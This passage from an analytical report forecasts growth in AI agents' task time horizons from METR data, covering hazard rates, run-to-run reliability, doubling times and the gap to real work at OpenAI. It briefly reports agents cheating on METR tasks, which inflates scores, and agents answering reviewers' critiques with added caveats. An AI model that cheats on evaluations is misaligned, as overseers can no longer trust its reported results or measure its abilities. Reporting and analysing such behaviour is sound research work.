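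The same ambiguity affects the comparison with people. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant hazard would predict a 6 percent success rate at 12 hours, but Ord observed that their rate was still above 20 percent. The fitted κ for people is 0.37, so with the same 50 percent horizon they would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, but the human curve also averages over people of different ability and tasks of different difficulty, and either could flatten it. Taken literally, a Weibull curve with that κ and a 50 percent horizon of 90 minutes gives people a 99 percent horizon of about a twentieth of a second. Nobody would judge professionals by that figure, and there is no better reason to trust 99 percent horizons extrapolated this way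 for agents.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides information that the curve lacks, because the curve gives only the overall success rate at each task length. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its attempts on two-hour tasks. If every task were a coin toss, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed half of the time.

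Zhao's method estimates k from this agreement between runs. Running a task twice exposes the agent to its hazards twice. If the hazard is constant, a single run of a task twice as long carries the same total risk. If the hazard rises during the task, a task less than twice as long carries that risk, because the added minutes are riskier than the earlier ones. If the hazard falls, the task has to be more than twice as long.

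One can compare the task length at which a single run succeeds half of the time with the length at which two runs both succeed half of the time. The ratio of the first length to the second is 2^(1/k). For example, if the first is two hours and the second is one hour, the hazard is constant.

Zhao applied this to the two sets of individual runs METR has released (about 42,000 and 24,000 runs). The estimated ratio was below 2 for every frontier model (one with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's own fit). It ranged from about 1.2 to 1.4 in the older release and from 1.3 to 1.7 in the newer one. No model of any size had a 95 percent confidence interval entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard.

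The evidence for a rising hazard is less solid. In the older release, the intervals excluded a constant hazard for all five frontier models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, Zhao could make that comparison for five frontier models, and the intervals excluded a constant hazard for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten frontier models in the newer release gave a clear result.

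Everything also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

- Two runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is given. A server fault that spoils several runs at once makes them agree for the wrong reason and makes the hazard look as if it rises. Comparing different batches helps, but Zhao's check for such correlation would usually miss a modest one.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR must not have repeated or discarded runs in a way related to their outcomes.
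- The single-run curve must really be log-logistic.
- A one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise k does not describe what happens during a task, and a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than human time.

The main mathematical argument is easy to check, but the reanalysis is new work by a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. The reanalysis gives good reason to stop treating a falling hazard as established, but weaker reason to believe that the hazard rises.

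### Success over many steps of the same task

Separating rising hazard from rising difficulty requires testing the same task at several lengths. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, built artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions or applying a series of edits to a string, and tested nine models on them at lengths from 2 to 32 steps. A curve with the same chance of success at every step, meaning a constant hazard per step, fitted best for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply.

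Mittal nevertheless argues that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last. The fall in accuracy does not show this, because the average includes runs that have already gone wrong, which the hazard excludes. Mittal also found that agents rarely recover from an error, so average accuracy would fall over a run even if the hazard were constant.

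Better evidence comes from a task in which the agent follows a hidden chain of links and must look up each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87 percent of runs with 8 links but only 13 percent with 16, where a constant hazard would predict 76 percent. Over the same increase in length, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 to 27 percent, where a constant hazard would predict 45. Success therefore dropped faster than a constant hazard predicts, even though the kind of task stayed the same. The samples appear to be small, at around 15 runs per length, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 links than at 4. All nine models tested are also far weaker than the agents of late 2026.

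The number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. When Mittal shortened the history a model could see, success declined faster with length. Giving the model all the operations in one prompt lowered its success but left the rate of decline about the same.

### When failures cluster in particular tasks

An agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task and measured how often all the runs in a group had the same outcome. If each run were an independent draw at the success rate that the fitted curve predicts for the task's length, about 60 percent of groups would have matching outcomes. In METR's data, 83 percent did.

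Merlet Echavarría measured the effect as a horizon in *The reliability gap* (2026), a preprint whose results Zhao reports. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, an even chance of four straight successes would require an 84 percent success rate on each run. On a curve with a slope of 0.8, the 84 percent horizon is 8 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, the four-run horizon would equal the 50 percent horizon.

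Other tests show the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks in a single attempt. It completed 25 percent in all of eight attempts, compared with the 2 percent expected if every task were equally hard. Khanal and colleagues also ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks. For the strongest of them, the variance in success rates between tasks was at least 2.4 times as large for long tasks as for short ones.

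Clustering matters because people can choose which tasks to review. On the log-logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons on METR's original suite, its 99 percent horizon is about 40 seconds, even though GPT-5 never failed on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The curve averages these tasks with ones GPT-5 has little chance of completing. With a doubling time of four months, the 99 percent horizon would take two and a half years to reach two hours. Someone who could identify in advance the third that GPT-5 completes reliably might stop reviewing those tasks now and keep checking the others.

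A handful of successful runs is not enough to be sure that an agent succeeds 95 or 99 percent of the time. Six successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only 61 percent. Someone with a one-off project cannot collect enough evidence, unlike a company that gives an agent the same sort of task hundreds of times.

The kind of work gives some guidance about which results to check. On a score that gives partial credit, Khanal and colleagues found that performance on software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while performance on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The agent's own confidence is less useful. Researchers at Princeton found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but has not become better at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they won't. An agent that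 succeeds 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reviewer choose which results to check.

Tasks also have to be sorted very accurately for the unreviewed ones to reach 99 percent success. Suppose an agent reliably completes 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, and a person picks 30 for review. If those 30 include 18 of the 20 failures, the 70 unreviewed tasks have a success rate of 97 percent. If they include 19, the rate is 98.6 percent, which is still below 99.

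## Extending the trend to future dates

The formula for the waiting time becomes simpler if H is already the horizon at the required success rate and the target is a test task, because it then needs no corrections for reliability or real work. With a doubling time of D months, the horizon after m months is H × 2^(m/D), which equals the target length L when

m = D × log₂(L/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed.

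In May 2026, METR put the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The horizon must double 1.4 times to reach eight hours and 3.7 times to reach 40 hours. If it doubles every four months, it would reach those lengths after about five and 15 months, in October 2026 and the summer of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 10 and 26 months, until early 2027 and the summer of 2028.

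An error in the starting horizon moves every date by the same amount. If the true figure in May was half of 3.1 hours, every target is one doubling time further off. An error in the doubling time moves distant dates more than near ones. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the eight-hour date by four months, the 40-hour date by 11 months, and the date for a working month of 167 hours by 17 months.

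The formula also describes a smooth line, but horizons rise in jumps when a company releases a better model. Mythos Preview raised the record 80 percent horizon from 1.5 to 3.1 hours. So a calculated date can easily be off by a few months even if the trend holds.

### Why doubling times range from three to seven months

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for the 50 percent horizon that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which year the fit starts and which tasks it includes.

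| Models released since | Original suite, 170 tasks | Larger suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means that horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year. At 89 days they grow 17-fold.

Horizons have grown faster since about 2024, so a trend fitted from 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one. A later start describes the current pace better but relies on fewer models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report suggested that horizons might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, but it based that estimate on only six data points.

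The choice of tasks matters because adding tasks does not change every model's time horizon equally. On the larger suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Lower values at the start of the trend line and higher ones at the end made it steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The top row shows 196 days for both suites partly because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

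METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure had a smaller effect. It lowered the 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. With the other models' values held fixed, that change lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which came out nearly three years apart, by only about five days. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart, it adds two weeks. Someone who estimates a new pace from the last two or three models can therefore mistake a change in method for a change in progress.

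A forecaster must also decide which models to count. Trend lines use models that were at the frontier when they came out, but METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. For example, in May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, and including these can make recent progress look faster.

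Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted the corrected data for frontier models since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 102 to 154. They also fitted a line to frontier models released before February 2025 and compared its predictions with results from the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer 50 percent horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction, almost two doublings ahead.

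A doubling time of about four months is therefore the better estimate of the current pace. Seven months is still useful as a scenario in which progress slows.

### The ceiling of the task suite

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that the original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in the data behind the Opus 4.6 result. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

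The data therefore barely constrained the upper end of the estimate. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of growth at a doubling time of four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

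Leaving out the longest measured horizons because they are unreliable makes growth look slower. Malo and colleagues follow METR's guidance and exclude any model with a measured 50 percent horizon above 16 hours, which removes Mythos Preview. Under this rule, a model with a true horizon of 15 hours stays in the fit if measurement error puts it at 10 hours but drops out if error puts it at 20, so the cut-off lowers the recent end of the trend line.

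Cheating can have an even larger effect. METR's estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the agent cheated. Counting these runs as failures may understate what the agent could have done honestly, and counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving them out discards evidence mainly from tasks where the agent found a shortcut, which may be the tasks it found hardest.

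The range for GPT-5.6 Sol covers 4.6 doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, the scoring rule alone moves a projected date by a year and a half. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a forecast about unsupervised work, because nobody would catch a false result before it was used.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the new measurements, which use much longer tasks and so can measure longer time horizons. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. Newsroom America, relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, also describes continued exponential growth and gives a doubling time of four months on the earlier plot.

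The reported figures agree reasonably well with the older measurements. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a horizon of about 40 hours, the frontier horizon doubled 1.3 times in five months, or once every 3.8 months. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different suites, the 16 hours is a lower bound, and the 40 hours is based on a round figure, "about a work week". Still, if growth had returned to the seven-month pace, the frontier horizon in September would have been only about 26 hours.

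The update makes little difference to the worked example. If the 80 percent horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 3.1 to 40 hours in 13 months, compared with 15 months if it doubles every four. The rate applies only to tasks whose results can be checked automatically, since models did worse on METR's new tasks that call for judgment.

Naam notes a rule of thumb that links the 80 percent horizon to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five index points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. Naam's figures for OpenAI's models imply an 80 percent horizon of nearly nine hours on METR's scale by the autumn of 2026. This fits the projection of eight hours by October, but the estimate converts one benchmark score into another and does not measure long tasks directly.

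### Whether growth will speed up or slow down

The calculation so far has assumed a constant doubling time, an assumption the next table relaxes. The table starts from an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours and a first doubling that takes four months. Each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 10 percent more. The 10 percent is arbitrary and chosen for illustration.

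| Task length | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5.4 months | 5.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 25 months | 37 months | 57 months |

The forecast dates for a working day or week hardly depend on whether growth speeds up or slows down at this rate, but the dates for a working year differ by more than two and a half years. Growth is called superexponential when each doubling is quicker than the last. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times of 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on add up to 40.

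The main argument for acceleration is that agents speed up the research that produces better agents. The strongest evidence is a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after working inside Anthropic from August to October, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. On Anthropic's internal capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that progress is about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls that number very uncertain.

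METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

Several forecasters expect very fast progress as a result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as saying that an intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027. It also quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

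If Naam's rule of thumb also held for Anthropic's index, progress at 1.9 times the old speed would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. The 3.6 months reported in November is much closer to the old pace. The two findings may still be compatible, because METR's November plot covers public models while the Anthropic report included unreleased ones, and because a recent change has little effect at first on a line fitted over several years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone can be read as showing a jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

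Naam suggests instead that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would speed up the company's index without speeding up the frontier. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR adds that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

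METR assumes steady exponential growth in its charts. In March 2025 it fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to the horizons of models released since 2019. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that small differences in early data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve flattens.

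That test is weaker support for constant growth than it looks. It predates every model with a 50 percent horizon of more than about an hour, and the doubling time since then has been shorter than in the 2019 trend. The measurements fit either a single change of pace around 2024 followed by steady growth, or a gradual acceleration. The data do not clearly distinguish the two, because they cover roughly a dozen frontier models since 2023, with errors as large as those for Opus 4.6. The two patterns give the same forecasts for next year but very different ones for 2029.

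The best argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9 percent, but if it uses half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Further gains then have to come from expanding the whole budget.

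Longer tasks may also be harder to train on. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result quickly, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm. A month-long project gives a model far fewer chances to learn from success and failure than a ten-minute exercise. But models can carry over skills from short tasks to long ones, and so far this difficulty has not visibly slowed the growth of time horizons. If the November figures are right, most of 2026 has passed without the predicted slowdown.

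The most defensible assumption for tasks up to a working week long is that time horizons will keep doubling about every four months. For tasks longer than a working month, a forecast needs an explicit view on whether AI speeds up its own development, and the published evidence on that is still limited.

### Published forecasts and their record

Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too cautious. She expected that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. GPT-5.2 had a 50 percent horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, so her forecast implied a doubling time of more than six months. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and Cotra wrote that a 24-hour limit was no longer very plausible with ten months of progress left in the year. She also pointed to well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler.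 Agents had done these imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons suggested. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, the frontier horizon passed 24 hours at least three months before the end of the year.

By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Its superexponential line put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. One commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential forecast and could not see how any AI model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon before the year ended.

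The commenter was right about 2025, when the best result was GPT-5.2's 55 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached three to four hours in April 2026, so the scenario's line was ahead by roughly four to six months. The gap seems to have grown since. According to Naam, the scenario had agents doing tasks that take people months by late 2026, whereas METR's update reportedly found that the best models can do tasks that take people about a week.

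The AI Futures Project later revised its forecasts, then shortened them again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz disagrees with the project about 2027, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research that year somewhat below 50 percent.

A forecast of that kind needs one more assumption than the formula for test tasks: the horizon at which an agent counts as able to automate research. Forecasters who agree about the trend can still predict dates years apart if they choose different horizons. For example, raising the requirement from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, which delays the date by 14 months at a four-month doubling time and by 25 months at a seven-month one.

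Malo and colleagues published dates that are easier to check, because they refer only to METR's tasks. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year. Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon, as measured by METR, was already longer than a working day. The later dates depend on whether the fit starts in 2023 or 2019.

| Task length and success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
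|---|---|---|
| Working week, 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month, 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year, 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

On the faster trend, agents reach 80 percent success on month-long tasks a year after they reach 50 percent, which is about the delay that the gap between METR's two horizons implies. If Astra did reach a time horizon of one working week in September 2026, it was three months ahead of the faster trend and 14 months ahead of the slower one.

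With Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours as the starting point and a doubling time of 129 days, the formula predicts 80 percent success on month-long tasks in May 2028, four months earlier than Malo and colleagues predict. They start from a fitted line that excludes Mythos Preview, rather than from the latest record. A fitted line is usually the safer starting point because a record can be high by chance, but here the 16-hour cut-off may have made the line too low.

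Malo and colleagues give an uncertainty band with their dates. For month-long tasks at 50 percent success, it runs from April 2027 to February 2028. They drew 10,000 random samples from their list of models, with some models repeated and others missing in each, and refitted the trend line to each sample. The band covers the middle 90 percent of the resulting dates. This method, called bootstrapping, measures how much the date depends on which models are in the data.

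The band treats each model's horizon as exact, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty in METR's measurements. For Opus 4.6, that uncertainty spans a factor of 13. Some of it cancels out when the slope is fitted, because a badly chosen task affects many models at once. But the task mix can still change the slope. When METR moved from its original task suite to a larger one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The human completion times for the longest tasks add more error, because most are estimates.

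The band also leaves out uncertainty about the starting year. Starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2023 moves the date for a month-long horizon from September 2027 to November 2028, nine months past the end of the band. Every sample also fits a straight line to past models, so resampling can't produce a future change of pace. A change of pace was already under way by February 2025, and in the test on models released after that, the older trend predicted horizons that were too short for all eight.

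## From test tasks to real work

The real-work ratio (the horizon on test tasks divided by the horizon on real work) varies widely between kinds of work. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which has measured how often agents finish tasks its own researchers give them.

### Why test tasks are easier

Lee describes the tasks behind METR's chart as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody has decided what needs doing, the goal changes halfway through, or colleagues disagree about whether the result is good.

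METR was aware of this from the start. In 2025 it rated its tasks for "messiness", which included having to coordinate several streams of work in real time, according to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*. Agents at the time almost always completed test tasks that take people under four minutes, but METR noted that they could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Each errand may be short, but an assistant has to know which meetings can be moved and when to ask.

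A test task has to contain everything a stranger needs, because METR times people who know nothing about the project. Employees rely on old emails, past conversations and knowledge of where things are. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, in which models have to find the context themselves. One finance task simulates a private equity deal and spreads the relevant facts over about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12 percent across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. The tasks have an eight-hour limit, and 12 percent is far below what a time horizon of about a work week would suggest for tasks of that length. However, the limit applies to the agent's run and doesn't measure how long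 a person would take.

Automatic scoring also misses problems because a program checks only what its author thought to test. The maintainer of a software project also wants code that other people can read and that fits the rest of the project, so an agent's change can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge (accept into the project). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes research on this problem that used SWE-bench Verified to study how benchmark success translates into real-world effectiveness.

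Even a few such rejections would shorten the 80 percent horizon a lot. Suppose maintainers reject one in ten of the results that pass the tests, however long the task. Then 89 percent of results have to pass the tests for 80 percent to be acceptable, which halves the invented agent's 80 percent horizon from 45 to about 22 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon falls only from three hours to 2 hours 24 minutes. If maintainers reject one in five, the agent can't reach 80 percent at any task length. Failures unrelated to task length can thus make the real-work ratio much larger at 80 percent than at 50 percent.

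Mistakes on a test also have few consequences, because the agent works in an isolated copy of a system and each run starts afresh. This makes test tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives as a reason to expect every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field.

### How the horizon varies between kinds of work

For that comparison, METR combined published scores from nine existing benchmarks with measured or estimated human times. Where it had only an overall score for a model, it assumed the average slope from its own task suite. The results are dated, since they cover models up to 2025, but few other studies have put such different kinds of work on one scale.

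| Kind of work | 50 percent horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

Agents that operated websites and desktop programs were about two years behind agents that wrote software, but they improved at a similar pace. Inaccurate mouse clicks may partly explain the lag. They were involved in 75 percent of the failures examined in the paper that introduced OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks. Self-driving fell further behind every year, and it was the only domain in which METR used data from outside a benchmark. One case is weak evidence, but it shows that progress in the real world can be much slower than progress on tests.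 METR said it did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

In some domains, time horizons hardly make sense. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos under two minutes and still answered 67 percent correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR warns against using video length or job price to measure ability, because neither is a good predictor of what a model will get wrong.

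The real-work ratio can also be below 1. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises an investigation of agents inside AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program, finding security flaws or making code faster. METR's longest measured 50 percent horizon in February 2026 was 12 hours, so agents did better on this kind of work than their horizons suggested. They were much weaker when a task required strategic judgment or anticipating what an adversary would do.

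### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps the best designs were nearly acceptable but not worth using. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The ratings show the direction of progress, but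 a forecaster can't get a time horizon or a doubling time from them.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that is closer to a real project. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both.

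The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent, so they did not simply run out of time. Many of the problems that the human reviewers raised had already appeared in the agents' own automated reviews, and the agents had responded by adding caveats to the paper.

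There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had also spent months on these questions, so the rejections are consistent with a time horizon of about a week. But the agents went wrong on the first day, which suggests that poor judgment can also ruin much shorter tasks.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

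In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI described its basic method in a September report covering January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish and left out data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report uses an updated version of the method, so its numbers are not a direct continuation of the September ones.

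The estimates could be too high or too low. Agents may often fail at tasks whose outcomes are hard to establish, and leaving those tasks out would then make agents look better than they are. A classifier can also count work as a success because it looks finished. But researchers sometimes step in when an agent would have managed alone, and a measure of unaided success doesn't give the agent credit for those tasks.

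According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. A success rate that includes such tasks is therefore more than twice the rate of success without help. OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern" allows for human direction, which is how it could announce in the same report that it had one able to do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

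The kind of task matters more than its length. The table combines figures from OpenAI, from TechRadar and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Three rows, communication, analysis and research infrastructure, are broad categories with rates for August to October. The other rows are narrower types of task.

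| Work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas, while some working on the first stage said they had developed certain solutions jointly with an agent. The article also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

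Such a change can move the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring tasks and inference-code tasks. At the rates in the table, agents succeed at 52 percent of them. If researchers come to trust the agents and delegate four inference-code tasks for every monitoring task, the success rate falls to 36 percent. The rate rises if researchers learn which tasks agents are bad at and stop delegating them. OpenAI's September report says that researchers increasingly delegated long and high-level work, which suggests that the agents have improved more than the published rates show.

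### A horizon of 16 minutes

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. On this reading, agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI alone, since Google's chart covers only one period.

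OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, because two success rates at two task lengths are enough to fix METR's logistic curve. If the geometric midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour ranges, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, serve as the task lengths, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success in October by about 1.6. The October curve then has a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because Naam had raised the figure above what OpenAI's data show directly.

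The 80 percent horizon is so short because the success rate changes only slowly with task length. Doubling the length from under three hours to under six lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. At that slope, a task has to be about ten times shorter for the success rate to rise from 46 to 80 percent. METR's curves are sometimes this flat too. But at OpenAI, many failures probably have causes that shortening the task would not remove, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or missing context.

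Naam tries to correct for some of these, raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. If one task in ten was impossible for any agent, the 80 percent horizon on the remaining tasks rises from 16 minutes to 26, and if one in five was, it rises to 44. Whether to make the correction depends on what the forecast is for. Failures caused by broken tools reveal little about an agent's ability. Ambiguous requests, however, are a normal part of work, and a colleague would ask what was meant. A forecast of unsupervised work should therefore count it as a failure when an agent guesses wrong, because nobody will check the result.

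The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. The ratio of 33 compares 16 minutes with an 80 percent horizon of nearly nine hours, which comes from the rule of thumb linking the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's horizons. An error of five points in the index would double or halve the ratio. Using METR's measured 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview instead would give a ratio of 12, which is probably too low because the model came out in April and another company made it. At 50 percent success, the reported horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes on the October curve. ErnestScribbler calculates that all of METR's horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if its human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people.

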